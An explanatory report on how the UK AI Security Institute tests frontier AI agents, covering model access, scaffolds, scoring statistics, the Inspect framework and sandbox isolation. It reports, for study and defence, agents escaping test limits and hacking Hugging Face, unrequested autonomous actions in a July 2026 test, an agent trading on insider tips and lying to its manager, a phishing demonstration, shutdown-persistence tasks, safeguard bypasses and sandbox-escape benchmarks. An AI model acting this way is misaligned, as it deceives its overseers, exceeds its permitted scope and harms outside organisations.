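# What the UK AI Security Institute has found about the autonomous capabilities of frontier AI agents

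## The institute and how it tests agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that studies the risks of advanced AI and tests the most capable models, often before their developers release them. Part of its work concerns agents, which are AI models that use tools to complete tasks of many steps without a person directing each step. For example, an agent looking for flaws in a web server might connect to it, try an exploit, read the error message and try something else.

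The idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even these executives. He announced the institute that November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its founding mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

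The institute began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced its current name on 14 February 2025. Its original concerns ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI altogether, but eWeek reported that under the new name it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. That proved accurate for agents, as the institute had already tested autonomous systems in April 2024 and expanded those tests after the renaming.

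In July 2026 the government broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has over a hundred technical staff. Its role is to inform AI companies, national security bodies and other governments of its findings, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and the companies make their own decisions about release.

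### Access to models

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on the goodwill of developers (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). At Bletchley Park, companies agreed to testing, and by early 2024 the institute had tested a frontier model before its release. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025), the institute described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and said that both had given it tools and details of their safeguards that they do not publish.

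The testers often receive a checkpoint, a version of a model saved at one moment in its development. A pre-release result therefore applies to the version the institute tested, and customers may get a stronger one. For example, after the institute published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it received a newer checkpoint of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published that May, reports that the newer checkpoint completed both of the institute's simulated networks, one of which no model had completed before.

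Developers also switch off some safeguards for the tests. A model sold to the public will normally refuse to attack a network, and many developers also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. An agent that refuses a task scores zero, and the tester can't tell whether it could have done the work.

Events in September 2026 showed the weakness of a voluntary system. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says that Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release tests. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*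 (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan, asked whether the deal would last, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026) records that Chi Onwurah, a committee chair in the House of Commons, had already asked Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

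The institute also tests systems after release, so it can still test models it missed earlier. It needs nobody's permission to test open-weight models, since anyone can download them. But tests after release come too late to warn anyone before the public has the model.

### Why autonomy

Much of the institute's work concerns misuse, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. The harm from a chatbot is limited by what the user can do with its advice, but an agent carries out the steps itself. A user with little skill could therefore get an expert's result, and could run many copies of the agent at once.

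The AI Security Institute also tests for the kinds of abilities an AI system would need to escape human control, a risk that doesn't require a malicious user. It tracks these abilities before anyone has seen a system try to escape. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sorts the autonomy tasks into three groups. The first measures precursors, the general skills that more hazardous abilities depend on. The second contains simplified parts of AI research, because AI that does such research well could greatly speed up AI development. The third contains simplified parts of self-replication, in which a model would set up working copies of itself on other computers.

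By the summer of 2026 the institute had a further reason from its own laboratory, where agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. The institute concluded that harm can come from capable agents that exceed their authorised scope inside a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public models (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

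### One test from start to finish

The institute's testing procedure is simplest in its "narrow" cyber tasks. Many of these are capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text called the flag.

A person first writes the task, which might be a small web application with a flaw in its login page and, behind the login, a file containing a random string. The writer also needs to know how hard the task is. For over a third of its narrow cyber tasks, the institute timed human experts solving them. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which may be too high or too low. The institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse.

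Next the testers build a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the agent can act without reaching other systems. In this example, the sandbox would hold the web application and a second machine for the agent to work from. Isolation protects the outside world and helps keep the test valid, since an agent with open internet access might find a published solution.

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that turns the text into action, by giving the model tools, memory and a loop to work in. In a simple scaffold, the model reads the instructions and writes a command. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. More elaborate scaffolds split the task into parts or keep notes for the model. Test scores therefore depend on the scaffold as well as the model. The AI Security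 Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, by almost 40% compared with the best model in a minimal scaffold.

A token budget limits how long the agent's loop can run. It caps the text an agent may read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens, which are word fragments. For time comparisons on narrow tasks, the institute sets the budget at 2.5 million tokens, or roughly 1.9 million English words. That is low by current standards, and the institute has allowed up to 100 million tokens on its larger simulated networks. The institute acknowledges that the small budget and simple scaffold understate what recent models can do, but it keeps both to compare new models with older ones under the same conditions.

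Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because an agent passes if it submits the right string before the budget runs out. On a cyber range, a simulated network where an agent must chain many steps, testers can also count how many steps it completes. One of the institute's ranges has 32 steps. For both kinds of test, a person can read the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, to check whether it earned its score honestly.

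Testers run each task several times because a model's output is partly random, so the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* normally used ten attempts per task. In a July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, the AI Security Institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks. The tasks ranged from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that need an expert.

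### What the scores mean

The plainest score is the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Another is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent with a 7% chance of solving a task on any one attempt has about a 52% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The probability that it fails all ten is 0.93^10, or about 0.48.

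Which of the two figures matters depends on how the agent is used. An attacker who can retry unnoticed only needs to get in once, so pass@k is the better guide. A company that uses an agent to run its payroll needs it to work every time, and an agent with an 80% success rate would complete ten independent jobs without a failure only about 11% of the time.

This agent has a 48% chance of failing all ten attempts, so ten failures are weak evidence that it cannot do the task. Putting an average over many tasks into the formula can overstate how many tasks an agent will solve with repeated attempts. If an agent always solves seven tasks in a hundred and never solves the other 93, its average success rate is also 7%, but it will still solve only seven tasks after ten attempts at each.

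The time horizon summarises a model's results on many tasks as one number: the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Testers compare the model's success rates with the time experts need for each task, then estimate the length at which success falls to, say, 80%. For example, the institute estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the institute's test suite.

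The 16 minutes is how long an expert would take, and the agent may take more or less time. The figure also depends on the chosen success rate. Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so a model's horizon is longer at 50% than at 80%. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* plotted cyber horizons at 50%, while the institute's May 2026 figures are for 80%, so part of the difference between them comes from the method.

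The AI Security Institute calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" because models fail some tasks that people finish quickly and complete others that people find hard. To show the uncertainty, it randomly resamples its tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculates the horizon each time. This helps with chance variation but cannot make up for missing tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Once a model solves nearly all of those, its success rate never falls to 80% within the suite, so the testers can say little more than that its horizon is beyond the tasks they have. The institute uses horizons mainly to track how fast the best models improve.

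### Ability, tendency and permission

All these scores measure what an agent can do when testers remove obstacles and tell it to try. They don't measure what an agent tends to do without that instruction, or what it is allowed to do in ordinary use.

Self-replication shows the difference between what models can do and what they tend to do. By 2025 models could complete many of the AI Security Institute's simplified replication tasks on request, but the institute had no evidence of a model attempting to replicate spontaneously. To study what agents tend to do, testers have to give them an ordinary goal and watch how they pursue it, or search transcripts for behaviour that nobody asked for. The July 2026 incident accidentally provided evidence of such unrequested behaviour. Investigators reviewed 122 runs of a cyber test and identified 19 cases of autonomous action in ten of them, according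 to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Those agents had open internet access and the developers' safety classifiers were off, so ten in 122 is a poor estimate of how often a public product would do the same.

What an agent is permitted to do depends on the safeguards around its model and on the accounts and systems its user lets it access. In December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) cautions that the results do not describe the models as they are available to the public. How reassuring that is depends on how well the safeguards hold. In a review of its first two years of testing, the institute reported that it had found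 a way past them in every system it had tried.

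## The first agent tests, 2023 to 2024

The agents in the institute's first tests were far weaker than the GPT-6 models. In April 2024, the best of them failed most attempts at tasks a software engineer can finish within an hour. The institute later found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025. It also found that one model could by then complete tasks that usually require over ten years' experience.

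### Demonstrations and aims

The institute first showed agents in public at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, using demonstrations from outside researchers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gave an agent a single instruction, to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the exercise. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched the student accurately and drafted an email, but failed to finish setting up a fake university website or an account to send the email from.

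Apollo Research put an agent in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The researchers told it that insider trading is illegal, pressured it to make money and gave it an inside tip. The agent traded on the tip 70% of the time, and it often lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the demonstrations as a way to show policymakers the state of the field, not as robust research. A single scenario can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often agents would behave that way elsewhere.

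The institute published a statement in February 2024 explaining what it would measure more carefully. It named four areas: misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and autonomous systems. For autonomous systems, it wanted to know whether AI could copy itself online, persuade or deceive people, and create AI models more capable than itself. It had about two dozen researchers at the time. It said it would not declare any system "safe" and called itself a "secondary check" rather than a regulator.

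### The May 2024 results

AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024 (AISI, 2024). It had tested five language models that were already in public use, which it identified only by colour. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that AISI declined to say which companies made them.

The agent tests were mostly software engineering tasks. The institute sorted the tasks by its estimate of how long an expert would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine or making a web server, would take less than an hour. Long tasks, such as building a web application, could take more than four hours and up to 20. Most of the tasks, short and long, came from METR or from GAIA, a public set of questions that require an AI assistant to browse the web and reason in several steps.

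The scaffold gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. An attempt ended when the agent finished or ran out of tokens, with a limit of 300,000 on short tasks and 10 million on long ones. The institute ran each version of a short task ten times and each version of a long task five times. It compared its scaffold with others on the GAIA benchmark, where its own scaffold scored 25% and the best published one scored 32%. A better scaffold might therefore have raised the results somewhat.

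The two best models, Purple and Blue, completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks, and the Green model completed less than 10%. No model completed a long task, though some reached early milestones.

The institute reviewed failed attempts and found that agents often made small errors on short tasks, such as bad syntax. On long tasks, they began with good plans but didn't test their solutions enough or go back to correct early mistakes. They sometimes invented restrictions that weren't in the task or treated unfinished steps as complete. These faults do more damage on long tasks because later steps build on earlier ones.

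The cyber results followed a similar pattern. The institute used 83 public capture-the-flag tasks written for high school students, 12 written for university students and 10 it had commissioned privately. Each model had three attempts at each task and passed if any of them succeeded. The best models solved more than half of the high school tasks. On the university tasks, they could sometimes work out what a compiled file did, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Models did about as well on the private tasks as on the public ones, which suggests that they had not simply memorised published solutions, although ten tasks are too few to rule out memorisation.

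### Deciding what to test next

One of the institute's aims was to find out whether agents could speed up AI development. For this it needed some idea of what AI researchers do and how much of it a machine could take over. AISI funded Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, to interview researchers about this. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) reports that researchers disagree substantially about when AI will automate their work.

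The people Owen interviewed thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and pointed to AI's weaknesses in reasoning, originality and reliability. They expected near-term automation to concentrate on coding, but some predicted better assistants for human programmers while others predicted agents that would work on their own. The difference matters for the speed of AI progress because an assistant still needs a researcher to direct it.

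Most of the interviewees thought that AI able to solve the existing engineering tests would significantly accelerate AI research, which supports using such tests as a warning sign. But they also wanted harder, more open-ended tasks and finer measures of reliability, since an agent that succeeds only occasionally may waste more of its user's time than it saves.

In October 2024 the institute published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Much of it concerned how to test in limited time, because companies often gave testers access shortly before a release. The institute's answer was to test in tiers. Automated tests take a few days and cover many areas. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of manual work, and a large jump in ability leads to several weeks of expert testing, which can include experiments with human users. If the automated tests miss a dangerous ability,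 nobody runs the more thorough tests, and the institute said it did not yet know how often this would happen.

To save time, the institute had started writing its methods and drafting its reports before it received a model. Writing the methods first also makes it harder for testers to choose a favourable one after seeing the results.

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, was a larger problem. The institute said it was far from being able to claim that its tests came close to what a determined user could achieve. It asked companies for versions of their models without safeguards, the ability to train those versions further, and technical discussions with the staff who knew the models best. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they adjust a scaffold until it does well on a set of tasks and then report the score on those same tasks. The institute therefore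 kept separate tasks for development and for the final test.

The Institute also wanted tests that would give some warning before a model succeeded. Agents had scored zero on long tasks in May, but that score did not show whether they were close to completing them. Partial marks for reaching milestones would show progress earlier.

### Joint tests with the United States

The American government had its own AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together. Their first joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) appeared in November and covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes tested both models and gave the developers their first findings before release, and published the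 full results afterwards.

Each institute ran its own tests, using a similar agent with a simple scaffold. The agents again had a command line, Python and a file editor. For cyber tasks they also had Ghidra, a program that helps turn compiled software back into readable code.

The British cyber tests consisted of 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 32 of them private. Reviewers rated each task by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little security knowledge, an "apprentice" has one to three years of security experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from professional-level competitions. Both institutes gave each model ten attempts per task.

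For software, the British institute used 14 families of related tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR. They included repairing Linux machines, debugging small programs and finding the fault in a training run for an AI model. Agents usually had ten attempts at each version of a task, and three at each GAIA question. The American institute used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent has to improve a machine learning model, for example one that identifies marine wildlife in undersea photographs. It gave agents five attempts per task in the Sonnet test and ten in the o1 test. It converted the results to a common scale:

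normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

If the starting model is right 60% of the time, the best human version 90% and the agent's version 75%, the agent scores 50%.

The main scores are below. Cyber scores from the British tests are pass@10, and all other scores are averages over single attempts. The figure after ± is one standard error, which mainly reflects how much the score might change with different tasks.

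| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert cyber tasks (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice cyber tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Cybench (US) | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
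| MLAgentBench (US) | 57% ± 7 | 46% ± 5 | 48% ± 4 | 49% ± 7 |

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The testers compared the upgraded Sonnet with Anthropic's June 2024 version, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, OpenAI's o1-preview. The upgrade scored higher than the June version in most areas, but many of the gains were too small to be sure of. There were only 14 apprentice-level cyber tasks, so a score of 36% means five solved and 29% means four. By the testers' own formula, the standard error on the 36% is about 13 percentage points. The differences on Cybench and MLAgentBench could also be due to chance. GPT-4o was more clearly behind on the British cyber tasks, scoring 52% at the non-expert level and solving none of the apprentice tasks.

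All the models failed the three tasks that reviewers had rated at practitioner level or above. To see how far the upgraded Sonnet was from solving harder tasks, British testers gave it hints on some that it had failed. In one, it had to gain administrator access to a website by altering a cookie, a small file that identifies a user. It could not write a working attack even after the testers told it the right strategy and gave it an outline of the code. In another, it repeatedly found two of the three flaws it needed but could not exploit the third, which involved cryptography. The model would have needed a fairly skilled human partner to solve tasks at this level.

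Its machine learning score of 5% came from two tasks. It repaired a faulty training run in two of 20 attempts, and failed all ten attempts to write an efficient program to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. On the duplicates task it tried a wider range of solutions than the other models did, but it didn't test its programs on a small part of the data or measure what made them slow. The institute had seen the same lack of testing in May.

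The testers warned that they had adjusted their agents to work well with Claude models, which may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost and had access only briefly, so users would probably get more out of the model. The British institute also found faults in its software data and said that it might have counted some technical breakdowns as failures by the agent.

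### OpenAI's o1

The early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They rewrote prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. They compared o1 with the upgraded Sonnet and the three older models.

On the British tests, o1 mostly matched or trailed the upgraded Sonnet. Its score on apprentice-level cyber tasks is uncertain because the joint report gives 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. It did best on Cybench, where it solved 45% of the tasks (plus or minus 8 points) at least once in ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. The error ranges overlap, but o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that no other model solved. Neither o1 nor the upgraded Sonnet solved any task that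 took the first human team to solve it more than 75 minutes.

Task length still made a large difference. On British software and reasoning tasks that take an expert less than an hour, o1 succeeded on 55% of attempts, with a standard error of 7 points. It succeeded on 12% of attempts at tasks that take an hour or more, with a standard error of 8 points. The upgraded Sonnet scored 58% and 22%, but there were only three families of long tasks, and the standard error on the 22% was 16 points.

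In May, no agent had completed a long task, which the institute then defined as one that could take more than four hours. By December, it counted tasks of an hour or more as long, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. All the long tasks that agents completed in December were tasks of one to two hours. Every model failed all ten attempts at the duplicates task, which takes an expert about six hours.

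One family of tasks was closer to the institute's concern about losing control of AI. The agent had to make sure that a program would write a certain value to a file after the testers had shut the agent down, even if an adversary tried to stop it. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 21% of attempts and o1 in 11%. With ten attempts at each version of the task, Sonnet solved 71% of the versions and o1 solved 57%. The agents were instructed to do this, so the scores don't measure how likely they are to try it on their own.

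The two reports also show how much a score can depend on how the test is run. Between November and December, the American institute changed the number of attempts at MLAgentBench and the limits on each attempt. The upgraded Sonnet's average fell from 57% to 49%, and the June version's fell from 46% to 30%, although the models were the same. The testers acknowledged that the standard errors don't cover such changes. The British institute said it had too little time to judge the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities.

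## Inspect, the open-source testing framework, 2024 to 2026

AISI built Inspect, a Python framework, so that testers can compare models using the same tools, limits and scoring, and keep a record of all three. It released the code in May 2024 for anyone to use, and runs many of its own tests of frontier models on Inspect. Scores can depend on a test's settings. In late 2024, for example, the American institute changed the settings of one test between its two joint reports and got lower scores from the same models.

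JJ Allaire, the founder of Meridian Labs, created Inspect, which Meridian Labs now develops with the institute. Allaire's stated aim was to give governments, researchers and AI companies a common technical basis for testing.

### The parts of a test

According to AISI's main documentation for *Inspect*, a test has three components: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of problems, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer or guidance for grading). A problem can also include files for the agent to work on.

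The solver produces an answer to each problem. It can be a single request to the model for a quiz, while for an agent test it is the scaffold, with its loop and tools. A tool in Inspect is a Python function with a written description, read by the model, of what the tool does and what to pass to it. The standard tools include a command line, a Python interpreter, a text editor and web search, and testers can write their own.

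Testers can also use a commercial coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, as the solver. Inspect runs the product itself inside the sandbox and connects it to the model under test. This lets testers measure how a model performs in a scaffold that people use. The simple built-in scaffold, however, is easier to keep constant across models.

The scorer compares the answer with the target. Some scorers look for an exact piece of text. Others use an AI model to grade the answer, which is useful when a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, as with the question in AISI's *Tutorial* about how to store passwords securely. By default, the grader is the model under test, though the tester can name a different one. A separate grader is safer, because a model that has misunderstood a question may make the same mistake when grading.

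A tester can run the same test on another model by changing only the model's name in the command. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers, and with open-weight models running on the tester's own computers.

### One agent task, from prompt to score

The *Tutorial* includes a small capture-the-flag test. Its main settings look like this:

```python
Task(
    message_limit=30,
    dataset=challenges,
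    solver=react(attempts=3, tools=[bash(), python()]),
    sandbox="docker",
    scorer=includes(),
)
```

In Inspect's code, a `Task` is the whole test, and each problem in it is a "sample". In one sample, the agent might get a file of encoded text and instructions to find a flag that starts with "picoCTF".

Inspect first uses software called Docker to create a container, an isolated set of files and programs on an ordinary computer. It then copies the encoded file into the container. Each problem gets its own container, so an agent working on one problem cannot disturb the files of another.

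Next, the built-in agent, `react`, starts its loop. Inspect sends the model the prompt and descriptions of its two tools, `bash` for the command line and `python` for short programs. The model sends a command to list the files, and Inspect runs it in the container and returns the result. The model then reads the file, recognises the encoding and writes a few lines of Python to decode it. The output contains the flag, which the model submits.

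The `includes` scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the correct flag. If it does, Inspect marks the problem correct, which counts as 1 in the average. If the first submission is wrong, the agent can try again, up to three submissions in all. All submissions are part of one run, so a model that gets the flag on its third try scores the same as one that gets it on its first.

The 30-message limit covers the whole conversation. Each round takes one message from the model and one from a tool, so the agent has about 14 rounds to find the flag. Testers can also limit the tokens, time or money for a run. AISI's built-in scorers count an empty response as incorrect, so an agent that never gives an answer scores zero.

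If a command takes too long, or the agent tries to open a file without permission, the agent can receive the error message and try something else. But if Inspect loses its connection to the container, it ends the run and marks it as an error instead of passing the error to the agent. This helps testers separate technical faults from the agent's own failures. The institute said it might not always have separated the two when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

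Inspect writes a log with the prompt, the target, every message and tool call, the score and the settings. Testers can read the log in a web browser or turn many logs into a table for analysis. Another researcher who has the log can see which model, tools and limits produced a score.

### Inside and outside the sandbox

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The model usually runs on its developer's servers. The passwords and keys for the model can therefore stay outside the sandbox in which the agent acts.

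AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that a tool's code runs in the main testing program even when a sandbox is turned on, and that only the work the tool explicitly passes to the sandbox happens there. The `bash` tool passes its commands to the sandbox, but the web search tool does not, so an agent with web search can still get information from the internet when its container has no network connection. Any tool that a tester writes without using the sandbox also runs outside it.

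Testers can also easily make mistakes with network settings. By default, Inspect creates a Docker container without network access. But any Docker settings the tester supplies replace Inspect's completely, and Docker allows internet connections by default. For example, a tester who wrote a settings file just to give the container more memory would also open it to the internet, unless the file disabled network access.

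Some tests need several containers that can reach each other, such as one for the agent and one for it to attack. Testers can connect these through an internal network with no access to the outside. Inspect also blocks settings that would let a container change files on its host computer, unless the tester explicitly allows them.

The sandbox can affect scores too. By default, if a command produces more than 10 megabytes of output, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last part and do not report an error. An agent might then miss something at the start of the output and fail for a reason unrelated to its ability.

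### Choosing a level of isolation

In August 2025 the institute released a set of sandbox plug-ins and guidance on choosing between them. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the agent from escaping into the computer that runs the sandbox or damaging it. Network isolation controls which other systems the agent can contact, including those on the internet.

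Testers have to consider each kind separately. A strong barrier around the host does not protect other people's websites if the agent has open internet access, and an agent without a network connection could still damage its host through a weak barrier.

The toolkit supports three technologies. Docker Compose runs one or more containers and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers and starts or stops them as demand changes, which suits complex environments and large numbers of runs. Proxmox runs virtual machines, which each imitate a whole computer with its own operating system. AISI intends virtual machines for high-risk tests. They give stronger isolation than containers, which share the core of their host's operating system.

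Evaluators choose how to isolate a model based on what the task requires and what could go wrong. A Docker container without network access would normally be enough to test whether a model can fix a bug in a small program. A test in which a strong model attacks a simulated company network would need virtual machines on an internal network. AISI's guidance leaves the decision to the technical lead and the senior person responsible for each test. More capable models need stronger isolation, so a setup that was adequate for one model may not be adequate for its successor.

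Inspect now supports several other systems, including the cloud services Daytona and Modal. Its "local" option runs the agent's commands directly on the tester's computer, without a sandbox.

When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident. It was also considering how to defend Inspect against an agent attacking from inside the sandbox. In March 2026 AISI published a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape their sandboxes.

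A sandbox can also reveal more to an agent than its designers intend. In April 2026 the institute reported on an experiment that placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is a problem for testing as well as security, because an agent that knows it is in a government laboratory may behave differently from one that believes it is doing ordinary work. The institute made further changes to its test security after the July 2026 incident.

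### Repeated attempts and standard errors

Inspect can run each problem several times, with each repeat known as an "epoch". According to AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, Inspect first averages the repeats of each problem into one score, then averages those scores across problems.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of five tasks:

| Task | Successes in ten attempts | Success rate |
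|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% |
| B | 9 | 90% |
| C | 6 | 60% |
| D | 2 | 20% |
| E | 0 | 0% |

The average of the five success rates is 54%. Its standard error is:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of their success rates, which measures how spread out the rates are. With five tasks and a standard deviation of 43.4 percentage points, the standard error is 43.4 / √5, or 19.4 points.

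Treating the 50 attempts as 50 independent pieces of evidence would instead give a standard error of only about 7 points, which is far too small for estimating how the agent would do on other tasks. Ten attempts at task A show very reliably that the agent can do task A, but they provide little evidence about how it would do on a sixth task.

More repeats would not help much. With 100 attempts at each task, the standard error would fall only to about 18.9 points, because most of the spread comes from real differences between the tasks. With 20 tasks and a similar spread, it would fall to about 9.7 points. A tester who can do more runs and wants a more precise average should therefore usually add tasks. Repeats are more useful for measuring how reliable an agent is on a particular task.

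AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes several ways to show the uncertainty. The standard 95% confidence interval for the five tasks above would run from about 0% to 108%. This range includes impossible scores, which shows that five tasks are too few for the method to be useful. For pass-or-fail scores, AISI recommends the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%. If an agent attempts ten tasks once each and passes them all, the standard error is zero, as if its perfect score were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

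Related tasks need another correction. The software tests of 2024 used families of similar tasks, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Suppose each of the five tasks above came in four versions, and the agent did equally well on every version. The ordinary formula would treat the versions as 20 separate tasks and give a standard error of about 9 points. Inspect can instead calculate a "clustered" standard error, but only if the tester specifies which tasks belong together. This allows for the similarity within each family, and the result would be about twice as large.

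Testers also choose how to combine the scores from repeated attempts. Inspect averages them by default, but it can also calculate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) or the chance that all *k* succeed.

The agent succeeded in two of ten attempts at task D. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts, called pass@5, is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. It is 100% for tasks A, B and C, since the agent failed fewer than five times on each, and zero for task E. The average pass@5 across the five tasks is 76%. The simple formula for pass@k, applied to the overall success rate of 54%, would give 98%.

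The chance that all five attempts succeed is much lower, averaging 30% across the five tasks (100% for task A, 50% for B, about 2% for C, and zero for D and E). The same 50 runs can produce a headline score of 30%, 54% or 76%, so a score means little unless the tester says how they combined the repeated runs.

### Deciding when to stop

The formulas above use a simple average, which gives every task the same weight. In May 2025 the institute released HiBayES, a statistical tool for data with several levels. For example, attempts belong to tasks, and tasks belong to subjects such as cyber security or software engineering. A hierarchical model estimates all these levels together, so results on one task also inform its estimates for similar tasks.

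A hierarchical model is useful when an agent has made only a few attempts at a task. If the agent fails all three of its attempts, its raw success rate is zero. A hierarchical model would also use the agent's results on similar tasks, and would probably give a low estimate with a wide range of uncertainty. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with assumptions about which values are plausible and updates them with the data. With little data, the results depend more on those assumptions, so testers should check whether other reasonable assumptions would change the answer.

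In the third quarter of 2026 the institute released optstop, a tool for deciding when to stop repeating a test. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that good tests were taking longer and costing more, while developers were releasing models faster and leaving less time to test them. Most tests give every task the same number of attempts and, as Pilditch points out in *Knowing When to Stop*, continue even after the estimates have become precise.

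The optstop tool uses hierarchical Bayesian methods to direct attempts to where the uncertainty is greatest. In the example above, the results for tasks A and E would soon look settled, while those for task C would remain uncertain, so task C would get more of the later attempts. Every task stays eligible for further attempts, even if its results seem settled. The tool works for pass-or-fail results, ratings on an ordered scale and continuous scores.

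Inspect also lets testers write their own stopping rules. One rule in AISI's *Early Stopping* skips the remaining attempts at a task when the agent has consistently passed or failed it. Another concentrates testing on tasks near the limit of what the model can do.

Testers who stop early may miss a rare success. An agent with a 7% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail its first five attempts about 70% of the time, and testers who stopped there would record that it could not do the task. This small error hardly affects an average, but it matters much more for pass@k.

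### Reading what agents did

The institute usually reports average success rates, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says that these can hide important differences. The institute's tests also produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, which is far more than its staff could read closely.

Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs maintains, uses AI models to read transcripts. The tester writes a question, such as whether the agent refused to help, and a model answers it for every transcript with a yes or no, a number, a category or text. Testers can also use this to find faulty test environments and cases in which an agent noticed that it was in a test.

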